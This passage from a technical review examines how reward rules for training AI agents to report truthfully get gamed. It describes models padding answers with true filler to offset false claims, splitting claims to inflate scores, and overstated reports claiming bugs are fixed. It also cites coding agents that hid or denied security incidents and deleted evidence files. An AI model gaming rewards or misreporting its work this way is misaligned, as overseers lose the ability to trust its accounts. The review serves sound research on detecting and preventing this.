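| Smoothed precision, detail bonus (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Smoothed precision, relevance judge (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
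| All three, heavier bonus (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Training on smoothed precision alone raised precision by almost 25 points and produced more supported claims, but GPT-4o preferred the untrained model's answers more often. Adding the detail bonus further improved precision and detail but lowered the win rate to 36.9%. Judged only on precision and claim counts, this model would look like the best in the table.

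Chen, Kulikov and colleagues looked at the answers and found that the model was adding true but less relevant general statements. In an early experiment, they had asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. General facts are easier to get right than facts about a particular lawyer, so padding can raise both precision and detail.

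The extra 1 in the denominator probably had little to do with this. With 30 supported claims and 10 unsupported ones, another true claim raises smoothed precision by 0.0064 and plain precision by 0.0061. Nearly all the incentive comes from diluting the unsupported claims, which works under either formula. At that length, the smaller detail bonus adds only about 0.0003 more per claim, so the rise in supported claims from 30.0 to 38.3 is surprising. Some of the difference may be chance variation between training runs.

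The relevance judge made padding less rewarding. Starting from the same 30 supported and 10 unsupported claims, the model would need about 25 more true claims to make up for losing the judge's approval, but only about 14 with the heavier detail bonus. This fits with the padding coming back in the last row. For their main model, the team dropped the detail bonus and kept the relevance judge, though they consider the small bonus a reasonable choice for anyone who wants more detail.

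The study had no human evaluation, so the win rates reflect only GPT-4o's preferences. A judge like this would also need to see the records to assess a work report. Without them, it might well prefer OVERSTATED, which says all three bugs are fixed, to FAITHFUL. The claim verdicts would still count against the false statement, but the judge's preference could cancel part of that penalty.

### A smaller reproduction

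Amatya and colleagues tested this reward when they reproduced five training methods, and their results were much less encouraging. On biographies, precision rose from 35.8% to 36.9%, but the number of supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. The average reward stayed roughly flat during training. The original study had reported that precision rose from 25.9% to 47.1% on the same kind of question, along with an increase in supported claims.

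However, this training run lasted only 400 steps, about a tenth of the original, and updated a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The team also trained each method only once in its common comparison. They describe the result as a limit on what a tenth of the training can achieve, not a verdict on the method. Their first run omitted the relevance judge, but a second run with the full reward gave similar results.

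None of the five methods gave a substantial gain over the untrained model in the common comparison. For this reward, the only statistically significant improvement was 0.017 in F1@K on biographies, after a filter had removed irrelevant claims, and it was no longer significant when K changed from 20 to 23. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of short questions, fell from 41.6% to 23.1%, but it was already 23.6% after the supervised warm-up, so the reward can't have caused most of that drop.

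The reproduction also looked for filler claims, which the evidence supported but which didn't help answer the question. The reward rose with the number of filler claims in a biography, and 36% of the trained model's biographies contained at least one. When asked about a garden designer called Diego Suarez, the model said that it had no information about him and then explained what garden designers do. That answer scored 0.93 on smoothed precision. The relevance judge didn't prefer it, but it lost only 0.1 for that.

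These findings show that filler raises the reward, but not that training on the reward made the model write more filler. Comparing the number of supported claims before and after the relevance filter gives an average of about 1.4 filler claims per biography for the untrained model and 1.1 for the trained one. On a set of more general questions, the average rose from 4.0 to 4.4 after training. A longer run might have produced more filler, but the falling win rate in the original study is better evidence that training causes it.

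*Only Say What You Know* also reused the reward, replacing smoothed precision with plain precision, and got mixed results across four models. Average F1@K rose by 6.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.7 for Qwen3-14B, but fell by 0.7 for Qwen3-4B and 0.5 for Qwen3-8B. The original gains may therefore depend a good deal on the model. F1@K also gives credit for irrelevant facts, so these scores can't show whether the improved models were padding their answers.

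### One fact, several claims

An agent can increase its claim count without adding new facts by replacing "I fixed bug A" with "I found the cause of bug A", "I changed the code that caused it" and "bug A no longer occurs". If the records support all three, a sum gives the agent three points instead of one. The same change to OVERSTATED would raise its plain precision from 6/8 to 8/10. Splitting a false claim increases the penalty, so the agent scores best by splitting its successes into several claims and combining anything doubtful into one.

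Sometimes the checker itself splits the text into too many claims. In one biography that Amatya and colleagues examined, VeriScore listed "a community leader" and "an community leader" as separate supported claims about the same person, and in another it counted bare song titles as claims. When they ran VeriScore twice on the same responses, it returned identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them.

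Variation in how many claims the checker finds affects some rules more than others. Suppose every claim in a report is true, and the checker finds eight claims in one run and ten in another. Plain precision is 1 both times, but smoothed precision changes from 0.889 to 0.909 and a sum changes from 8 to 10. If two attempts in a group are equally good reports, standard group-relative training could give one an advantage of +1 and the other −1 because the checker divided their sentences differently.

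### Removing duplicates and filler

The simplest way to stop repetition from inflating scores is to merge duplicate claims. *DnDScore* (2024) filtered out repeated facts and found that most FActScore results changed by no more than two percentage points, though the score for one method of splitting text fell by almost four. It still recommends the filter. Small changes on ordinary text don't show that the filter is unnecessary in training, because a model that earns more for repeating itself may start doing so.

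Jiang and colleagues tested that possibility by training models to exploit FActScore. A normal model scored 54% on biographies, while a model trained to write trivial facts scored 83% and one trained to repeat easy facts scored 78%. They also took ordinary biographies, made about half of the supported facts false, and added sentences from the exploitative models. With enough added sentences, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the originals. PADDED works the same way on a smaller scale.

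A filter called CORE keeps the most informative set of claims in which no claim implies another. It measures informativeness by how surprising a claim would be to someone who knew only generic facts, such as that the subject is a person. With CORE, the normal model scored 50%, the trivial one 36% and the repetitive one 22%, so exploiting the metric no longer helped.

For work reports, "bug A is fixed" and "bug A no longer occurs" would count as one claim. Merging duplicates wouldn't affect PADDED much, because its seventeen trivial claims are all different. Weighting claims by informativeness might, since anyone would expect a coding agent to have opened some files. But this weighting might not discount the exact number of lines in a log, which is hard to predict even though few users would care about it.

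A relevance filter addresses filler more directly, if it defines relevance strictly. "I opened the settings file" is relevant to a coding task, so the filter has to test whether the reader needs the information. If it removed only the true claims that don't state reportable facts, and kept every false or unverifiable claim, FAITHFUL would have five supported claims out of five, PADDED two out of three and OVERSTATED two out of four. Their smoothed precision would be 0.83, 0.50 and 0.40. The filter should keep false claims, because removing them would let an agent be wrong about minor matters without penalty.

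Current filters make a lot of mistakes, though. In the human audit by Amatya and colleagues, counting cases where both annotators agreed, 99% of the claims the filter kept were relevant, but so were 45% of those it removed. Zhao and colleagues left out relevance filtering, partly because they hadn't seen completely irrelevant statements in the answers they examined. Leaving it out may be fine for evaluating an ordinary model, but less so for training one on a reward that rises with irrelevant true claims.

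Capping credit doesn't require a judgment about each claim. It works best if the penalty for false claims stays outside the division, so that extra true claims can't dilute it. For example, a rule could give a report min(S, 8)/8 for its S supported claims and subtract 0.5 for each contradicted one. FAITHFUL would score 1, PADDED 0.5, OVERSTATED 0.25 and TERSE 0.125. The seventeen trivial claims would still help PADDED reach the cap, but they would no longer reduce the penalty for its false claim.

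None of the experiments above tested this combination. An agent could exploit it by writing eight trivial truths and mentioning none of the failures, and it would get the same score as FAITHFUL. Lowering the cap would only reduce the number of trivial truths it needed. To prevent this, the scorer has to check the report's facts against a list of reportable facts instead of only counting them.

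## Should one false claim cost the whole reward?

A blunter way to stop true claims from making up for a false one is to give nothing to any report that contains a falsehood:

reward = 1 if C = 0, and 0 otherwise

FAITHFUL and TERSE score 1, while OVERSTATED and PADDED score 0. If the four form a group, the first two each get an advantage of +1 and the other two each get −1. Under plain precision, PADDED had a positive advantage.

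A stricter version also withholds the reward if any claim is unverifiable. The four reports score the same under both versions, but the choice between them matters in training. The experiments below used factual writing, instruction following and answering questions from documents, not work reports.

### What the rule prevents

If one false claim costs the whole reward, PADDED's seventeen trivial true claims don't raise its reward, because adding true claims can't change a 0 to a 1. Splitting one success into three claims doesn't raise the reward either. If every claim is true, the reward is the same whether the checker finds eight claims or ten.

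All-or-nothing scoring is also less likely to reward changes in style. A continuous score can shift slightly with phrasing, and group-relative training can turn that small difference into a large advantage. With all-or-nothing scoring, two accurate reports get the same reward regardless of wording, as long as the checker judges both correctly.

Partial credit can slow learning. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) proved for a simplified model that training can stall on mediocre outputs for arbitrarily long if those outputs start out more likely than the best ones. They then trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two added constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint met, and the other gave a point only for meeting both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, partial credit sometimes taught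 the model only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. In some exceptions, partial credit succeeded and all-or-nothing failed.

An agent that describes its successes accurately but its failures inaccurately is in a similar position. OVERSTATED gets a reward of 0.75 under plain precision, and training could converge on reports like it.

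### The main experiment

Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B on factual questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. Before training, they saved up to ten web pages for each question. Each model then answered every question eight times. A search program picked out the eight saved passages most relevant to each answer, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, checked the whole answer against them in a single pass. The answer scored 0 if the checker found a clear contradiction and 1 otherwise. The team told the checker not to treat omissions as errors and to accept statements that the passages neither supported nor contradicted. Skipping claim extraction made the process two to four times as fast as using VeriScore.

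The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. For long answers, the hallucination rate is the share of claims that retrieved evidence doesn't support. For short answers, it is the share of questions answered wrongly. The continuous reward is the share of claims that VeriScore labels as supported.

| Training | Hallucination, long answers | Hallucination, short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
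| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Continuous reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| All-or-nothing reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

Models trained with the two rewards differ in hallucination rate by only about 3 points on long answers, but by almost 15 on short answers. On AlpacaEval, the continuous reward lowered the model's score by 12.5 points, while the all-or-nothing reward lowered it by less than one. The all-or-nothing reward also did better with the smaller model, where the gap was wider on long answers (37.7% hallucination against 46.9%) and narrower on AlpacaEval (43.0 against 38.4).

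In biographies, Qwen3-8B's average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The model had mostly stopped making false claims. This is the best evidence that all-or-nothing scoring doesn't have to make a model uninformative.

Two details of the set-up probably contributed to the AlpacaEval gap. The team planned to stop training once a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any general benchmark, and it ended the continuous run at about half the usual length for that reason. The continuous reward also apparently lacked a relevance judge, which repaired a similar loss of quality for Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. The gap may therefore be due more to that particular continuous reward than to partial credit in general.

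### Which part of the design matters

Chen, Asai and colleagues also tried a reward of 1 for a VeriScore of at least 0.5 and 0 for anything lower. This reward was still sensitive to style, and the quality of the answers fell. The threshold is also very lenient. All four example reports would earn a reward of 1, so the agent would learn nothing from a group made up of them.

Another variant kept the single-pass check but had the checker give a rating from 0 to 10. The model learned to exploit the checker's bias toward certain styles. A third variant, the "conflict-only" reward, led to less relevant answers. The team concluded that the method works because it judges the answer as a whole and gives no partial credit.

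None of these variants combined claim-by-claim verdicts with zero tolerance, though, which is what a designer who already has the verdicts would use. *MARCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closer. Its model answers a question from a set of documents and splits its answer into smaller questions and answers. It then answers the smaller questions again from the documents, without seeing its first answer. The reward is 0 if every answer matches and −1 otherwise, which ranks attempts the same way as 1 and 0 would. The team chose this reward to keep the model from settling for partly correct answers, and Llama-3.1-8B hallucinated substantially less after training. The checks focused on numbers, which are easier to compare than a claim like "fixed C".

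### Why long reports lose

Suppose each claim in a report independently has a 0.97 probability of passing the check. A report of eight claims then passes with probability 0.78, and a report of twenty with probability 0.54. Each new claim multiplies the expected reward by its own chance of passing, so adding a claim can never raise the expected reward, and an empty report always gets full marks. In the terms used earlier, the break-even point is 1.

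This may matter less for work reports than for biographies, because an agent can copy most of its facts from a log. If each claim had a 99.9% chance of being correct, a twenty-claim report would be free of errors 98% of the time.

If one false claim lost the whole reward, the checker's mistakes would matter more than the agent's. FaithDetector wrongly flagged about 2% of accurate claims in real work reports. At that rate, TERSE would pass 98% of the time, FAITHFUL 85%, and an accurate report of twenty claims only 67%. Under plain precision, the same mistakes would lower each report's score by an average of 2%, regardless of length.

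The stricter version is far more exposed to a checker wrongly rejecting claims. The audit by Amatya and colleagues implied that VeriScore might reject about 27% of the claims that the evidence supports. If those rejections were independent, a report of eight accurate, well-evidenced claims would keep its reward about 8% of the time. But a checker may well make the same mistake on every attempt in a group, which would give them all a score of 0 without favouring the shorter ones.

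The checker could also make the opposite mistake and miss a false claim, which could encourage padding again. A checker that reads a whole report at once might overlook one false sentence among nineteen true ones, and PADDED would then get full marks.

Li and colleagues reduce random errors by running their checker several times and taking the majority answer. If a checker wrongly flags 2% of accurate claims and its mistakes are independent, a majority of three runs wrongly flags about 0.1%, and the twenty-claim report passes 98% of the time. Repeated runs of the same model tend to share mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller. A scorer should also distinguish a false claim from a failed check. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to describe images faithfully, removes the credit for a confirmed violation but not for a lost connection or an unreadable verdict.

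### What stops the model from saying nothing

If an empty answer always scores 1, it may seem odd that the model trained by Chen, Asai and colleagues kept writing biographies. One reason is that their training also penalized drift, meaning how far the model's output probabilities move from those of the starting model. The model maximizes

reward − β × drift

In theory, the best solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Every answer that scores 1 gets the same multiplier, so the likelihood of FAITHFUL relative to TERSE stays the same as before training.

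Small checker errors can upset that balance. If they lower FAITHFUL's average reward by just 0.01, its odds relative to TERSE fall by a factor of 28 when β is 0.003 and 22,000 when β is 0.001. Real training stops well short of this theoretical solution, but a small change in β could still matter.

In the paper's experiments, the model learned to give brief, uninformative answers and did worse on AlpacaEval when β was 0.001. Setting β to 0.003 prevented this, but the paper also lists 0.001 as the setting for its main Qwen3-8B run, so it isn't clear what value is safe.

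Other rewards for faithfulness have the same weakness. In *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B trained without a drift penalty ended up writing sentences such as "A film was made." It scored 99.8 out of 100 on the faithfulness reward, while its score for matching the expected answers fell from 35.2 to 0.5. Qwen3.5-9B's average answer shrank from 74 words to 14 without the penalty, but only to 60 with it.

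Answers also lost a lot of content under the stricter version. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave a reward of 1 to answers in which every factual sentence had support and 0 to the rest. The checklist score in the table measures how many of the key points for a question an answer covers.

| Model | Fully supported answers | Checklist score | Factual sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
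| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, untrained | 20.6% | 0.364 | 19.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, trained | 51.2% | 0.163 | 8.6 |

In early runs, the DeepSeek model's answers became much shorter within a few training steps, so the team added a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge. The checklist score still more than halved. The rule voided the reward for unsupported statements as well as contradicted ones, which may explain why this score fell while the number of correct claims in the biographies held steady. After training, the biographies still contained about five unsupported claims each, so this stricter rule would probably have given most of them a reward of 0.

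The mix of attempts in a group can also push a model toward saying less. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" in short question answering. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and refusals, and such a group reinforces the refusals whenever they score higher than wrong answers. The same would happen with reports. If seven attempts each contain a falsehood and the eighth is TERSE, TERSE gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38, so the agent learns to write less before it has produced a full and accurate report.

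### When every attempt fails

If every report in a group contains a false claim, every reward is 0 and the group provides no training signal. *SEVA* (2026), which trains a model to verify facts, warns that this can happen whenever an output has several required parts and the model can't reliably get all of them right.

If a report earns a reward only when every claim passes, a report with one false claim scores the same as a report with six. Suppose each claim independently has an 80% chance of passing. A report of twenty claims then passes 1.2% of the time, and 91% of groups of eight attempts contain no success. With eight claims per report, the share of groups with no success falls to 23%. Making one of the twenty claims certain to pass would raise the report's chance of passing only from 1.2% to 1.4%, so there is little reward for correcting one error at a time.

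All-or-nothing scoring therefore suits an agent that already writes some fully accurate reports. For an agent that almost never does, Shang and colleagues cite earlier work in which starting with partial credit and later switching to all-or-nothing scoring did better than using all-or-nothing scoring throughout.

### A later comparison

*Only Say What You Know* used both rewards as baselines for its own method and found almost no difference between their F1@K scores, averaged over five sets of questions. Its continuous reward included the detail bonus and the relevance judge.

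| Model | Untrained | Continuous | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.8 | 59.5 | 60.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

For Qwen3-8B, the all-or-nothing reward raised precision from 60.2% to 62.7% but lowered recall from 79.4% to 76.2%. On biographies, precision fell from 30.7% to 29.6%. This is hard to reconcile with the original study, where hallucination in the same model's biographies fell from 76.2% to 45.8%. Differences in the training data, the checker or the length of training could explain the discrepancy. These scores don't cover short answers or AlpacaEval, where the two rewards had differed most for Qwen3-8B in the original study. The reproduction by Amatya and colleagues didn't include the all-or-nothing reward, so the large reduction in hallucination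 reported for that reward still lacks independent confirmation.

### Softer versions

A designer could allow a set number of errors. If a report fails only when it has at least two contradicted claims, a twenty-claim report with 97% reliable claims passes 88% of the time instead of 54%. But OVERSTATED and PADDED would also pass, because each has only one contradicted claim, and the agent would have no reason to drop "fixed C". A percentage limit is no better. At 5%, PADDED would pass because its one false claim is exactly 5% of its total, while OVERSTATED would fail. If the aim is to allow for the checker's mistakes, repeating the check is safer than letting the agent make a false claim without penalty.

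The number of errors allowed could depend on how serious they are. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) cancels the reward if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. A similar rule for reports could allow one slight exaggeration but no outright falsehood. The rule could also apply only to critical claims.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) uses all-or-nothing scoring within each group of criteria, then takes a weighted sum of the groups. If claims about bugs, tests and files formed three equally weighted groups, the false claim "fixed C" would remove a third of the full reward from both OVERSTATED and PADDED, and adding trivial true claims couldn't restore it. A second false claim, about the tests, would remove another third, so the agent would gain from correcting either one.

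A gate, a factor that scales down the whole reward when a condition is broken, can also stop short of zero. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), which trains customer-support agents, rule violations reduce the reward to 40% of its value at worst. A similar gate on plain precision would give OVERSTATED 0.30 and PADDED 0.38. This keeps some training signal in groups where every attempt contains a false claim, but in those groups padding raises the reward again.

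Wang and colleagues made their all-or-nothing score half of the reward and the checklist score the other half. With this mix, 49.9% of the DeepSeek model's answers were fully supported, almost as many as with the all-or-nothing score alone, and its checklist score rose to 0.457. Qwen3-4B's share of fully supported answers fell more, from 41.2% to 25.8%.

With a sum like this, a false report can still earn credit for what it covers. *HARPO* (2026) avoids this by rewarding writing quality only in responses that its checker judges free of hallucination. Training on hallucination alone had quickly produced shorter, more cautious responses. For work reports, a second reward of this kind could rank FAITHFUL above TERSE while giving nothing to OVERSTATED or PADDED. It would have to detect, however, that TERSE leaves out the deleted file.

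## How can the score measure what a report leaves out?

Coverage is the number of facts a report contains divided by the number it should contain. The second number is harder to determine. Researchers have used a fixed number of claims, a prepared checklist, or a list drawn from source material. The training experiments below used factual writing, medical questions and customer support. Only the figures on what coding agents omit or deny come from agents' reports on their own work.

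### A fixed number of claims

F1@K treats an answer with K supported claims as complete. *HalluLens* describes K as a stand-in for the number of supported facts users care about, which nobody can observe. Raising K from 64 to 178 lowers GPT-4 Turbo's score from 95.0 to 66.4.

Amatya and colleagues found that scores for identical answers shifted by more than 0.1, and the shift wasn't proportional across models. One model they trained answered biography questions in a few words. It scored 37% as much as the untrained model when K was 5, and 10% as much when K was 29.

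*Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) calls such targets "inherently brittle" because the number of facts a good answer needs depends on the question and the level of detail requested.

For work reports, even the right K wouldn't be enough to detect omissions. In the constructed example, which has five reportable facts, setting K = 5 gives OVERSTATED and PADDED the same full recall as FAITHFUL, even though neither discloses any of the three failures.

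### A prepared checklist

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that uses a list of specific facts for each question. A model compares the answer with every item and marks the item consistent, contradictory or missing. The reward then uses the number of items with each mark:

recall = consistent / (consistent + contradictory + missing)

precision = consistent / (consistent + contradictory)

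checklist reward = ⅓ × recall + ⅔ × precision

When the checklist is the five reportable facts, FAITHFUL scores 1. OVERSTATED and PADDED each have two consistent items, two missing and one contradictory, because "fixed C" contradicts the entry for bug C. Both therefore have a recall of 0.40, a precision of 0.67 and a reward of 0.58. PADDED's seventeen trivial claims match nothing on the checklist, so they don't affect the score. TERSE has a recall of 0, but its precision is 0/0, so the designer needs a separate rule for reports that address none of the items.

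Because the formula adds recall and precision, a short report can score high even when its recall is low. A report that stated one of the five facts correctly and left out the rest would score 0.73.

It also ignores any claim that no checklist item covers, such as OVERSTATED's claim that the changes "will hold up in production". The method therefore adds a truthfulness term, the average probability that each claim in the answer is true, as estimated by a separate model. Because the term is an average, filler can again dilute a false claim. A variant scores only the claims that the checklist doesn't cover, but filler could dilute that average too.

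The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B trained on different combinations of these terms. The questions come from the LongWiki set and require encyclopaedic answers.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | F1@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.661 | 0.435 | 0.511 |
| Checklist only | 0.678 | 0.424 | 0.508 |
| Truthfulness only | 0.369 | 0.724 | 0.422 |
| Both | 0.681 | 0.552 | 0.568 |

Training on truthfulness alone made the model much more accurate but nearly halved its recall. Adding the checklist restored recall and kept part of the gain in precision. But recall in this table is the capped claim count with K = 32, so it doesn't show whether the model learned to include the particular facts on its checklists.

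To build the checklists, the team had the base model answer each question, checked its claims against Wikipedia, kept the supported ones, and removed duplicates and minor facts. This suits their aim of getting the model to state more of what it already knew. The same method would be a mistake for work reports, because if agents habitually leave out failing tests, a checklist compiled from their reports will leave out those tests too.

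Preparing the checklists and the truthfulness model took about 20 hours, but the team could reuse them in every later training run. An agent leaves different records each time it attempts a task, so the scorer would need a new checklist for every attempt.

### A list drawn from the records

Jafari and colleagues built their lists from sources instead of from models' answers. For each question, they retrieved documents, extracted short factual statements, merged duplicates and had a model rate each one's importance. They tested six older models. On one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about 8 claims for every fact on the list and covered 44% of the facts, with a precision of 29%. GPT-4o-mini made about 5 claims per fact and covered 43%, with a precision of 39%. Judging completeness by the number of claims would have greatly overstated Gemini's advantage.

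In open-ended writing, however, any such list is debatable. No model covered more than 11% of the listed facts when writing biographies. Some of the missing facts were probably important, but two good biographies of the same person can differ in what they include.

A work report leaves less room for that kind of disagreement. The user asked for particular things, the task has an end, and the records show most of what happened in between. The software that runs the agent logs its actions, so leaving an action out of the report doesn't remove it from the log.

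The raw log would still make a poor list of what a report should include. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' final messages with their logs in more than 5,000 real sessions. Sessions averaged about 65 logged actions, such as reading a file or running a command, while the final messages averaged fewer than four claims. The messages referred to about one action in eleven. That figure somewhat overstates the omissions, because the method matched each claim to at most one action, even if the claim summed up ten edits.

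Messages covered about the same share of the log whether or not the user later had to correct the work, so rewarding agents for covering more of the log seems unlikely to give readers the information they need. It would also favour PADDED, whose trivial claims each match a log entry.

The scorer has to select the facts that matter. For a coding task, it could list the outcome of each thing the user asked for, the latest result of each check, and any lasting change the user didn't request. In the example, that gives exactly the five reportable facts.

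Coverage also depends on how finely the scorer divides the list. If it split the fixes to A and B into three entries each, the list would have nine entries, and OVERSTATED's coverage could rise from 0.40 to 0.67 without any change to the report. But if the scorer writes the list before reading the report, the agent can't raise its coverage by splitting its own claims.

The closest published training method seems to be Jhaveri and colleagues' method for clinical notes, which, like work reports, describe a recorded event. The method checks each note's claims against the conversation with the patient and measures recall over claims drawn from that conversation (cited in Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Eat Your Precision*).

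### What the list can miss

A list drawn from records leaves out whatever the records leave out. *Auditable Agents* (2026) makes this point about a measure of how many phases of a task a log covers. The measure can't distinguish a phase that never happened from one that happened but wasn't logged. *Auditable Agents* suggests having the system explicitly log the start and end of each phase.

Some records also show less than others. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) describes tests in which a file could take the place of a software module and run unwanted code. In most runs where the code ran, the agent's final report didn't mention the security issue. Thirteen reports mentioned it, but three of them denied that the code had run. Independent logs showed that it had run 2, 6 and 19 times in those three cases.

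In some runs, the agent also deleted or overwrote the file that the code had left behind. A log of changes to the file system preserved the evidence, but a scorer that built its list only by comparing the project before and after the task would have missed the incident.

Work that the agent didn't do is harder to list because the log has no entries for it. For the plugin tested with a mock client, the most useful fact for the user was that nobody had started it in the real program. The scorer has to infer this from the absence of a test, so it must decide which tests a careful agent would have run.

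The scorer can also misjudge whether a report mentions an item. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judge whether logs supported agents' claims. It agreed with a human reader on only 55 of 99 difficult claims, and in 37 of the 44 disagreements it accepted a claim the human had rejected. A stronger model should do better, but a lenient one would give agents credit for facts they had only hinted at.

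### Combining coverage with precision

Coverage alone doesn't penalize false claims. Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions, rewarding each answer for the weighted share of prepared criteria it met. Coverage soon levelled off, but the answers kept getting longer and less accurate. On new questions, GPT-5.4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's in only 10.6% of comparisons.

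The alternative, FORK, combines coverage with a stricter form of precision that counts a sentence only if it is correct and necessary. To judge necessity, a grader gives each criterion one point of credit and divides it equally among the sentences that address it. A sentence is necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold, so three sentences that make the same point can all fall short. With FORK, coverage stayed about the same and the trained model's win rate rose to 68.0%.

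Most rewards of this kind combine precision p and coverage c in one of two ways. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2pc / (p + c)

The other is a precision-led product, which multiplies precision by a factor that rises from 0.3 to 1 as coverage increases:

p(0.3 + 0.7c)

The table shows the results of applying both to the four reports. The last column is F1 calculated with FORK's stricter precision, assuming a claim is necessary only if it correctly states a reportable fact.

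| Report | p | c | F1 | p(0.3 + 0.7c) | F1, stricter precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAITHFUL | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| OVERSTATED | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| TERSE | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| PADDED | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.16 |

FAITHFUL comes first in every column by a wide margin. TERSE comes last or joint last because it contains none of the reportable facts. A designer who thinks a false claim is worse than an empty report would need to add a further penalty for contradicted claims.

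PADDED still beats OVERSTATED under both standard formulas, because its trivial claims raise its precision. The stricter precision reverses that order, but it also lowers FAITHFUL's score by almost a quarter because of three claims of ordinary detail. That seems too harsh if the detail helps the reader check the work.

### Why F1 is weak on precision when coverage is low

If coverage is much lower than precision, F1 is close to twice the coverage, whatever the precision. An agent that omits most of the facts it should report therefore gains little from making its claims more accurate. The table shows how much each score rises when precision improves from 0.5 to 1 and coverage stays the same.

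| Coverage | Gain in F1 | Gain in p(0.3 + 0.7c) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

F1 is 0 for any report with zero coverage, so it provides no training signal when no attempt in a group states a reportable fact. The product still gives higher scores to attempts with fewer false claims.

Low coverage also encourages guessing. Suppose a report contains eight claims, all true, that cover one of the five reportable facts, and the agent considers guessing at a second fact. A correct guess raises F1 from 0.333 to 0.571, while a wrong one lowers it only to 0.327. Guessing therefore raises the expected F1 if the guess has more than about a 3% chance of being right. Under the product, the break-even point is about 26%.

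If the eight claims already cover four of the five facts, the break-even points for the fifth are 30% and 41%. All these break-even points are far below the 80% or 90% confidence that would be needed with a penalty of 4 or 9 for a false claim. Under either formula, an uncertain guess at a reportable fact can therefore raise the expected score, which is another reason to penalize contradicted claims separately.

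### Rewards for a customer-support agent

*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* compares these rewards most directly. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues trained an agent to answer customers' questions about a referral programme. The agent looked up customer records and company rules but couldn't change anything, so its replies were not reports of its own work.

The team had a human operator's reply to each of 4,270 past conversations, and they split each reply into claims. Coverage measured how fully the agent's reply expressed those claims. Precision measured how well the evidence the agent had looked up supported the agent's claims. A judge assigned both scores after comparing all the attempts at the same conversation, so they are not exact counts like those in the constructed example.

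An operator's reply is an imperfect list of what to say, because operators can see information the agent can't. A separate checking agent found full support for 74.8% of 8,680 factual claims in operators' replies. The team therefore tested two versions of coverage, one using all of an operator's claims and one using only the verified ones.

They trained Qwen3.6-27B on each reward and tested it on 500 other conversations, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. The hallucination rate is the share of text answers that contained an unsupported or distorted statement or broke one of the company's rules for replies. Intent match is the share of all outcomes, including handoffs to a human, that addressed what the customer needed.

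| Reward | Hallucination | Intent match | Text answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 68.6% | 89.0% | 72.3% |
| Precision | 24.8% | 61.8% | 77.6% |
| Coverage, verified claims | 76.7% | 86.8% | 81.2% |
| Coverage, all claims | 82.4% | 89.4% | 81.6% |
| F1, verified claims | 32.5% | 68.3% | 81.2% |
| F1, all claims | 39.1% | 72.6% | 81.2% |

Training on coverage alone made hallucinations more common than before training. Training on precision alone produced the fewest hallucinations, but more than a third of the outcomes no longer addressed the customer's need. The team attributes this to evasive replies that were short or left parts of the question unanswered. F1 with verified claims recovered 6.5 points of intent match but raised hallucination by 7.7 points.

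Counting only verified claims lowered hallucinations by about 6 points under both coverage and F1, but it also lowered intent match by 2.6 points under coverage and 4.3 under F1. When a reward gives credit for a fact the agent cannot find, the agent can earn that credit only by guessing.

The same applies to a list of reportable facts. In the Biome case, only a later check revealed the formatting error. The error shouldn't be on the agent's list if the agent had no way of running that check, but it arguably belongs there if the agent could have run the check and didn't. Stoianov and colleagues make a similar distinction, measuring coverage against what the agent could have looked up and precision against what it did look up.

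### Replacing F1 with the product

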